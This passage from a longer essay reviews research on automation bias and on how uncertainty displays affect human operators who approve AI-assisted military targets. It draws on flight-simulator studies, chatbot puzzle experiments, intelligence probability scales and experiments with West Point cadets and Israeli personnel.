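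On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that 82 per cent of its instructions were right when 94 per cent were. Students can evidently regard a machine as fairly unreliable and still not check it. Their errors were more closely linked to a feeling of shared responsibility. The more strongly students agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", the more wrong instructions they followed, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. They answered this question after the flights, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

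The experiment gives less support to the idea that attention moves elsewhere. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick, students with the aid should have tracked the target better than those without it. Their tracking was not reliably better, and they reported just as much effort.

In Skitka's report, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall than those without it, with about 11 more on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without automation outperformed those with it, but that is true only of those 12 events. If a mistake on one of them did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. In targeting, the ratio could be far higher, because a wrong approval can kill the patients of a clinic while a missed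 target may only mean a second drone flight.

Skitka's second study tested whether adding another person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others formed 48 pairs, in which both members were responsible for noticing events. The second student in each pair also solved multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions across all conditions. Pairs did not do reliably better than individuals, although the study could have been too small to detect a slight improvement. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed but not the number of events missed.

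Skitka adds that a parallel NASA study found the same problem among professional pilots in two-person crews, though it had no pilots working alone for comparison. An approval chain with three signatures may therefore contain fewer than three independent checks, because officers who rely on the same label are likely to make the same mistake.

### Recommendations, information and workload

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) studied a task closer to targeting than flight monitoring is. In its "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, participants chose friendly units to attack enemy ones. Some versions of the software only organised the relevant information, and others recommended a decision. When the software was right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When it was wrong, they were less accurate,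 and with the more reliable of the two systems tested, accuracy fell more with recommendations than with information alone. With the less reliable system, errors in both kinds of support hurt performance.

A likely reason is that organised information still leaves the operator a decision to make. If the screen shows "long building, two lorries today, interior last photographed in 2018", she has to work out what the building is and may notice that she can't. If it shows "depot, recommend strike", she only has to agree. The first screen takes longer to use, which reduces the speed gain that forces buy the software for.

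In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency arises mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review mainly concerned with health care, similarly found that workload, difficult tasks and shortage of time can make automation bias worse.

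Lyell and Coiera (2016) argue in *Automation bias and verification complexity* that people can rely too much on software even when they have only one task, if checking its advice is mentally demanding. An operator who only reviews nominations may therefore still trust the software too much. In the flight simulator, checking meant glancing at a gauge, but to check the entry "ammunition depot", an operator may have to find the photograph, read an analyst's note and discover that three reports have the same origin.

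Expertise could reduce automation bias or make it worse. A photo interpreter with 20 years' experience may recognise a clinic immediately, but her knowledge will not help if years of seeing correct labels have convinced her that looking at the picture is a waste of time.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If software is right 99 times in 100 and an operator has ten seconds for each recommendation, she will see 1,000 recommendations in just under three hours. On average, ten of them will be wrong, or one every 17 minutes. In any batch of 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that she will see no mistakes.

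If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, nearly every check a reviewer makes will confirm its output. If she approves everything without looking, she will also be right 99 per cent of the time, and her superiors will have trouble telling her from a careful colleague. They will also have few software errors to use in measuring how well she catches them.

Her doubts will usually be mistaken too. If after ten seconds she can tell a valid recommendation from an invalid one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the software, she will object to 9 of the 10 wrong recommendations, but also to 99 of the 990 right ones. Only 9 of her 108 objections, or one in 12, will be justified. The same arithmetic applies to people flagged in a population with few combatants.

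The force's response to her objections then matters a great deal. The illustrative penalties used earlier are 100 for a wrong nomination, 10 for a missed valid target and 1 for a referral.

| Policy | Wrong nominations approved | Valid targets lost | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Treat her objections as final | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1,090 |
| Send her objections for a longer check | 1 | 0 | 108 | 208 |

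If her objections are final, she does slightly worse than someone who approves everything, but her objections are useful as a reason to look again. At five minutes each, the 108 longer checks would take nine hours, compared with 83 hours for checking all 1,000 recommendations. This calculation assumes that the longer check is always right and that she keeps objecting. She may stop objecting if she learns that 11 out of 12 of her objections are wrong, or if colleagues complain about the delays.

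The operator may also become less attentive. Skitka's students rejected about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions. If the operator did no better, she would approve six or seven of the ten wrong nominations. More time would not necessarily prevent this. In a 1990s simulation of automatic target tracking, some participants failed to recognise a reliable tracker's errors despite feedback and enough time to correct them.

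A more reliable system can be safer even if its operator catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 recommendations. The first is right 90 per cent of the time and keeps the operator alert enough to catch 80 of its 100 mistakes, so 20 get past her. The second is right 99 per cent of the time, and she catches only 2 of its 10 mistakes, so 8 get past her. But a force may also use the more reliable system to process more targets. If that system made 2,500 recommendations and she caught the same share of its mistakes, 20 would get past her, as many as with the first system.

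### What a 30-second limit changed

Time pressure could worsen automation bias because it leaves less time for checking. People short of time also tend to stick to one method, even a poor one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effect of a time limit at the University of Pennsylvania, as part of three experiments with 1,372 people in all.

The participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

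In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a laboratory without a time limit. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. People without the chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy was 45.8 per cent without the chatbot. With access to it, accuracy was 71.0 per cent on puzzles where its answer was right and 31.5 per cent where its answer was wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers overall (77 per cent against 65), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

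In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle.

| Result | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
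| Correct answers by frequent users when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct answers by frequent users when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often. The two figures, 74.6 and 72.3 per cent, are close, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. The limit clearly made people less accurate, with or without the chatbot. Part of that decline may come from people running out of time, since the researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong.

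In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a Stanford Daily opinion article about targeting, Gupta (2026) gives a much more alarming figure, writing that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The figure comes from a separate calculation in the paper, which combines the experiments and compares only two outcomes, following a wrong answer and rejecting it in favour of the correct one. The estimated odds ratio is 3.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a nearly tenfold increase in the odds.

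People already followed wrong advice about three-quarters of the time without the time limit, so that share could not have tripled even if these odds did. Under the time limit, it rose by only about 4 points. The share of cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2 per cent, while the share in which they rejected it but gave another wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. Most of the change in the odds therefore comes from people who resisted the chatbot but did not solve the puzzle.

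This difference matters for targeting because an operator who doubts that a building is a depot can refuse the nomination without knowing what the building really is. A participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and then gave another wrong one failed the puzzle, but the same doubt would have been enough to stop a strike. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a short deadline makes people approve more wrong recommendations, and better evidence that it makes them worse at working out the truth themselves.

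It also shows why people under pressure want such tools. Among those with 30 seconds, frequent users answered 71.3 per cent of the puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right, while the whole timed group answered 32.6 per cent correctly without it. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose how often to use the chatbot, but it suggests that good advice can more than make up for the lost time. An armed force that removed the software without extending the deadline might make worse decisions.

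In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0 per cent. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. In war, operators often get no immediate feedback.

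### From volunteers to a targeting cell

People can do worse with wrong advice than with no advice, and this finding has the best recent support. Shaw and Nave found this in all three of their experiments. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also did worse with wrong predictions than without software. These studies used new tasks and software, so they extend the older result rather than repeat the flight experiment.

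Recent studies provide less evidence for other findings. Shaw and Nave varied the time allowed in only one experiment. Their chatbot always answered when people asked about a puzzle, so they could not test what happens when software misses something without signalling it. The missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' study resemble omission errors, but the software in that study announced that it was abstaining. The difference between missing 3 per cent of events and missing 41 per cent still comes from students tested in a simulator in the 1990s.

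It would be a mistake to apply any of these percentages to military targeting. Most of the participants were students or paid volunteers, and none could lose more than a little money. An officer who is answerable for deaths may check recommendations more carefully than they did, but she may also welcome a recommendation she can point to if the strike goes wrong. Experiments with soldiers and officers are a better guide to which response is more common.

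The error rates were artificial too. The flight aid failed on 12 events in about 67 minutes, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers on about half the puzzles. Software that makes far fewer mistakes gives people fewer chances to learn that they should check it, while frequent failures could instead lead to algorithm aversion.

Most participants also worked alone, whereas a target nomination usually passes through several people. Those people may catch one another's mistakes, particularly if they use different evidence. Skitka's results with pairs are a reason not to assume that they will, but two students at one screen are a poor model of an analyst, a lawyer and a commander with different duties.

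In one respect, checking was easier in the laboratory than it is in war, because the gauges in the flight simulator were always accurate and every puzzle had a correct answer that a participant could work out. An operator who compares the label "depot" with an outdated target record may find that they agree because both are wrong. She can then approve the strike even after making the checks that the flight students failed to make.

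## Whether showing uncertainty improves operators' decisions

If operators accept too much advice because it all looks equally sound, one remedy is to show them how uncertain each recommendation is. An operator who has two minutes to review two buildings, one with a confidence score of 0.6 and the other with 0.95, can spend that time on the less certain one. Sceptics expect her to ignore the number, misread it, or trust the recommendation more because a number makes it look scientific.

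A simple calculation shows what an operator could gain from seeing the software's uncertainty. Suppose the software labels 1,000 buildings and gets 90 per cent right among the 600 with clear images, but only 60 per cent among the 400 with unclear ones. The operator's own judgment is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds.

| What the operator does | Correct labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 750 |
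| Follows it every time | 780 |
| Follows it on clear images and her own judgment on unclear ones | 840 |

If she knows only that the software is right 78 per cent of the time overall, her best policy is to follow it every time. A good confidence score lets her pick out the 400 weak cases and judge them herself, which adds 60 correct labels. The gain disappears if the software also shows a confidence of 0.9 on unclear images, or if cloud lowers her accuracy as much as it lowers the software's.

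### Aids for soldiers and pilots

Some of the research closest to targeting concerns combat identification, which means telling friends from enemies on the battlefield. In one type of system, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the person in the sights may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

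What silence means depends on the base rate of enemies as well as on the equipment. Leaving civilians aside, let e be the share of enemies among the people he meets and f the share of friends whose transponders fail to answer. If enemies never answer, then

P(enemy, given no answer) = e / (e + (1 − e) × f).

If half of the people are enemies and 20 per cent of friends' transponders fail to answer, a person who doesn't answer is an enemy 83 per cent of the time. If only one in ten is an enemy, the figure falls to 36 per cent, even though the equipment is the same. A soldier who knows only that the transponders work 80 per cent of the time can't tell these two situations apart.

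Researchers at Defence Research and Development Canada tested how people use a related aid, an automatic target detector, in simulated shooting tasks. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, they first told each soldier how reliable the detector was, usually between 50 and 100 per cent, and how likely it was to detect a soldier as opposed to a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, reported that people who knew about the detector's bias identified targets more in line with it. People also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias.

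Motherboard concluded that the aid helped most when soldiers knew how far to trust it. Hollands's statement doesn't go that far. The improvement he described came from having the aid at all, whereas knowing its bias changed which way people leaned. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets:

d′ = z(share of enemies shot at) − z(share of friends shot at),

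where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A soldier who shoots at 80 per cent of enemies and 20 per cent of friends has a d′ of about 1.7. If information about the aid makes him readier to shoot, he may shoot at 90 per cent of enemies and 34 per cent of friends. His d′ is still 1.7, so he has become no better at telling them apart.

Aviation provides better evidence that a confidence display can help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence in its current performance.

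The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups had some information about reliability, so the experiment supports showing confidence for the current case instead of a general average. Case-specific confidence also produced the 60 extra correct labels in the example.

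However, a pilot can tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether the response to the ice is working, and can change it if not. A targeting operator has no such feedback and can change her decision only before the strike. A continuously updated display of confidence could still be useful in dynamic targeting, where new video may weaken an identification while the attack is being prepared.

People may also respond to signs of authority that have little to do with the case. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection task with an imperfect aid. They described the aid as an expert or a novice and set its stated confidence at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. People were more willing to comply with the aid when it was described as an expert and its stated confidence was high. This is sensible if the description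 and the confidence are both accurate, but a contractor can describe a product as an expert regardless of how well it performs.

A display can also make operators accept more recommendations without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose that half of a system's recommendations are right and an operator accepts 70 per cent of them at random. With a new display, she accepts 90 per cent, still at random. She may report more trust in a questionnaire, but she still makes the right decision only half the time. Studies of confidence displays therefore need to report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

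### Words or percentages

Intelligence agencies have long argued about whether to express uncertainty in words or numbers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), gives American analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and assigns each term a fixed probability range.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
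| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, "very likely" covers probabilities from 0.80 to 0.95, including the hypothetical depot's 0.9. If operators approved 1,000 "very likely" targets and no later check removed any, between 50 and 200 would be wrong. "Almost certain" covers both 1 mistake in 20 and 1 in 100, and under the illustrative penalties used earlier, that difference determined whether a target was nominated or referred. The scale is better suited to reports on a foreign government's plans than to setting a threshold for attack.

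Analysts may not use the scale much. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a contributor who claims to have written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used it. The contributor would prefer broader categories, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within a few percentage points. That objection is weaker for image labels, which don't forecast human behaviour.

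Others object that numbers make a guess look rigorous. The Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in a 2015 memorandum that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) quote the memorandum in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* and test the concern behind it on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel.

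In the first experiment, people read about a proposal for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. Some saw the probabilities in words, and others saw them as percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely" (65 per cent) that the hostages were in a certain compound, "very likely" (80 per cent) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there, and "unlikely" (35 per cent) that the raid would harm civilians.

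| Group and scenario | Change in average support with percentages | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, all three scenarios | −0.10 | No |
| The same officials, drone strike only | −0.08 | No |
| 199 other officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 | Yes |
| 1,458 online respondents, all three scenarios | −0.45 | Yes |

Percentages did not make people more willing to act, even when the estimates were favourable. They also made the 199 officials more inclined to wait for further information, raising average support for delay from 3.14 to 4.11. These results are evidence against the concern that numerical estimates lead decision makers to take risky action. The evidence that percentages make officials more cautious is weaker, because it comes mainly from the rescue scenario. Officials' support for the drone strike, the scenario closest to targeting, hardly changed.

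The percentages may also have made the rescue look worse than the words did. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research that found people usually take "likely" to mean about 69 per cent, "very likely" 85 and "unlikely" 16. On those readings, the rescue has a 59 per cent chance of success (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16 per cent chance of harming civilians. The percentages imply 52 and 35 per cent. Respondents did see the seven terms laid out on a scale, which may have corrected some of these readings. If it didn't, part of the extra caution came from learning that the risk to civilians was about twice what the word suggested, which is a good argument for showing the number.

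More caution does not necessarily mean better judgment, because the scenarios had no correct answer and hostages can die because of a delay. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people thought harder about the risks or disliked basing a decision on numbers.

In their second experiment, the researchers could score the answers. Officials and online respondents estimated the probability of statements about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages did worse than those who chose from the seven terms. Among officials, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 14 per cent higher with percentages. Other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent.

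The main reason was excessive certainty. Officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 per cent when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. The weakest forecasters accounted for much of the loss in accuracy, and those better than the median showed no significant difference between numbers and words. Professional analysts may do better still, since earlier research cited in the paper found their estimates underconfident on the whole.

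Numbers may therefore work better for the people who read estimates than for some of the people who produce them. In a target record with a confidence field, an analyst could choose "likely" from a menu, and the operator's screen could show "likely (55–80 per cent)". The operator would then see the official meaning of the word, and the analyst wouldn't have to give a more precise estimate than she can support.

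Training might also improve operators' decisions. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Training this short could be given to every operator. But it improves the estimates people make themselves, and an operator could become less sure of her own estimates while still accepting a machine's as readily as before.

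### Likelihood and the evidence behind it

A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgment is true from analysts' confidence in how they reached it. In the earlier example, 18 correct nominations out of 20 gave a confidence interval from about 70 to 97 per cent. With 1,800 out of 2,000, the estimate would still be 90 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 89 to 91. An operator has far more reason to wait for another drone flight in the first case.

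ODNI requires analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in that assessment in separate sentences, with "very likely" in one, for example, and "low confidence" in another. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, which observations would change it. For the depot, an operator who saw "one photograph from 2018; guards at the gate would strengthen the case" rather than just 0.9 would know to look for guards on the video.

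Unexplained statements of confidence have misled readers before. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among the estimates that used confidence language without defining it. The same ambiguity now arises in software, because developers call a classifier's score "confidence" although it is meant as a probability. An operator with an intelligence background could read "confidence: 0.9" as a statement about the quality of the sources.

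### Confidence scores and explanations in AI experiments

The broadest evidence on AI advice comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed tasks such as medical diagnosis or spotting fake reviews. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

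Vaccaro and colleagues found that people performed better with AI than without it, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither showing the system's confidence nor explaining its recommendations significantly changed this gap, and the paper suggests that researchers pay less attention to both.

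That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The analysis mostly compares different experiments, and those with confidence scores may also have had harder tasks or weaker software. It also groups accurate scores with misleading ones, so the scores could have helped in one experiment and done harm in another. The results varied enormously between experiments, so an average effect near zero is compatible with a real benefit for pilots facing ice. That average is still a strong reason not to assume that displaying just any confidence score will improve decisions.

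The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people worsened its results by 0.54. One experiment in the analysis used the same interface and equally accurate software on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
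| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the software. A photo interpreter who can see the image may therefore make good use of a score of 0.6. A commander who sees only a symbol on a map cannot check the score against his own judgment, so he can use it mainly as a reason to send the case to someone else. Only three of the experiments tested a fixed division of work between people and AI. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to show an advantage.

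Explanations help an operator only if they look worse when the recommendation is wrong. For example, "long building, lorries at the gate" is a plausible reason for the label "depot" whether the lorries carry shells or grain. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments likewise gave a short explanation with its wrong answers, and people followed most of those answers. A more useful explanation would include evidence against the label, such as ambulances parked outside, or identify missing evidence.

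### Choosing a display

The same doubt about the depot could appear on the screen in several ways.

| Display | Example | Main reason to use it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Storage building: 90%" | Operators can compare cases and apply a threshold | They stop looking if nearly every score is high |
| Words | "Very likely a storage building" | Analysts' own estimates may be less extreme | Readers substitute their own meanings |
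| Frequency | "9 of 10 such labels were right" | Less numerate readers understand it more easily | "Such labels" may come from different terrain |
| Range | "70–97%, from 20 checked cases" | It shows how thin the evidence is | Readers may notice only the upper figure |
| List of alternatives | "Depot or farm store" | The operator still has a question to answer | She may choose whichever comes first |
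| Warning by exception | "Interior last seen in 2018" | It saves attention for doubtful cases | The absence of a warning looks like approval |

McGuirl and Sarter's experiment with pilots provides the best direct support for showing confidence that changes with the case, but it compared updated confidence with a general average, not percentages with other formats. Gardony and colleagues report that frequencies such as "1 out of 10" communicate uncertainty more effectively than percentages, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. To give a frequency, designers must also state what they counted. They can write "9 of 10" beside an image label if they have tested similar images, but they would find it hard to say which ten cases a score for the enemy's intentions is based on.

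Ranges are harder to interpret than they look. Gardony and colleagues describe an alternative, the hypothetical outcome plot, which shows possible results one after another instead of a fixed bar. Viewers estimate the spread of results better with these animations than with error bars. A planner estimating where bombs might land around a hospital could benefit from watching 20 possible impacts, but an operator with two minutes for each building has little time to do so.

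A list of possible labels can show the operator whether uncertainty affects the decision. If the list is "farm store or workshop", she can drop the case without finding out which is correct, because neither is a target in itself. She must not approve anything if the list is "depot or clinic" until someone finds out more. A score of 0.55 for the first label would look the same in both cases. The danger is that a list with only one label looks certain. With conformal prediction at 90 per cent coverage, some single-label lists will leave out the correct label, and nothing on the screen will show which ones.

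Warning operators only when necessary is meant to save their attention. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose a method that detects when a person trusts a system too much or too little and then tries to correct that trust. Taylor's slide presentation on trust in automation draws a guideline from their work, that a system should show cues for correcting trust only when someone's trust clearly needs it. In the experiment summarised in the slides, every type of cue matched people's trust to the system's ability better than no cue did. In targeting, software could intervene after an operator has approved 40 nominations without opening an image, but it would have to distinguish a careless operator from one whose 40 cases were easy.

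None of these results shows what happens when people approve targets at the pace armed forces want. The online respondents in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's surveys took 17 minutes on average, whereas an operator may have two minutes or much less for a building. An Israeli experiment that added source data to the screen and research on how cadets respond to stated confidence come closer to the conditions in a targeting cell. Until someone compares the formats under a realistic deadline, the safest choice for the depot is probably a short label with a measured frequency, plus a warning about the old photograph. A force would then have to check whether operators reject more wrong nominations with this display, not just whether they say they like it.

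## Experiments with military personnel

Soldiers and officers might treat software's advice differently from the students and paid volunteers in most experiments. They train for decisions about force and expect to answer for the results, which could make them more careful, but they also learn to rely on their equipment and act quickly. Researchers have tested military personnel in the United States, Israel and Australia. None of the experiments found the complete deference to software that many critics of military AI expect, and participants in the Israeli one trusted the software less than they trusted human analysts.

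### Aircraft identification at West Point

The most detailed results come from West Point, which trains future U.S. Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public.

The public sample came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little more were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most experienced. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

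Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer, then in most rounds received a recommendation from a source labelled on screen as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

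The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

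The rates in the last row are higher than those in the second because they leave out the trials with correct advice, in which nobody could follow a wrong recommendation. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice on 20 of about 258 opportunities (7.8 per cent) and the public on 143 of about 796 (18.0 per cent). Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and experience with it changes these rates only slightly. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

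The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because the totals look too large. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round had AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds would have had it. The 516 trials in the table therefore seem to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet's first answer.

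If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as rejecting correct advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If their first answers were equally accurate in the easier rounds, about 199 of the 229 supposed rejections came from cadets who already agreed with the AI, and only about 30 were real. The paper's finding that cadets and the public were equally averse to the algorithm is therefore doubtful. The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem, because it counts only people who changed their answer.

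Even a real rejection does not necessarily show distrust of the software. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer simply because she is confident in it.

### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains why cadets followed wrong advice less often. All cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them how AI works and how to use it responsibly. On an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. Judging by Horowitz and Kahn's curve, this difference should bring cadets closer to appropriate reliance.

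However, neither experience with AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets' advantage may come from something else, such as military training in general or the kind of people who apply to West Point and get in. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same cadets before and after a course on AI, or assign the course at random.

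Differences in skill may also explain part of the gap between the groups. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a source that may be more accurate, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The cadets could usually do the task, so they had less reason to change their answers. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly.

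Cadets also changed their answers more often when the source was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the advice was attributed to an AI or a human analyst made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). The public's rates hardly varied with the source's testing status or with whether it was an AI or a human. On the same measure, cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials overall and the public in 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent for overall switching, so the levels are uncertain, but in both sets of figures cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

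Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the description as a sign of well-founded trust. Preferring a tested system to an untested one is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets, who had no way of knowing this, gave the description extra weight.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on current technology and that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little. The first argument is sound, but using chatbots in the intervening three years may have made people more or less willing to accept a computer's advice. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Only 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited took part.

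The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because that would have required rounds in which the software failed to report something that participants could still act on. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on.

### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

The Israeli experiments came closer to real targeting decisions. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments used a detailed replica of a decision-support system that forces have used for targeting.

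The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, presents two possibilities. Decision-makers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about the software's limits and about who would be accountable for a mistake.

The results supported the second possibility. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The abstract makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion,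 and adds that they led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

A reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier's post, describes the added detail as three items of source data for each strike. The reader also writes that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If this is accurate, a force that wants consistent decisions has to consider who reviews the targets as well as what the screen shows.

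Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the difference between the software and the officers. With so many participants, even a modest difference can be statistically significant. If 1,000 people were split evenly into two groups and about half approved the strike, a difference of just over 6 percentage points would be enough. A difference that size would be a good reason to doubt that soldiers treat software as infallible, but it would leave most approvals unchanged.

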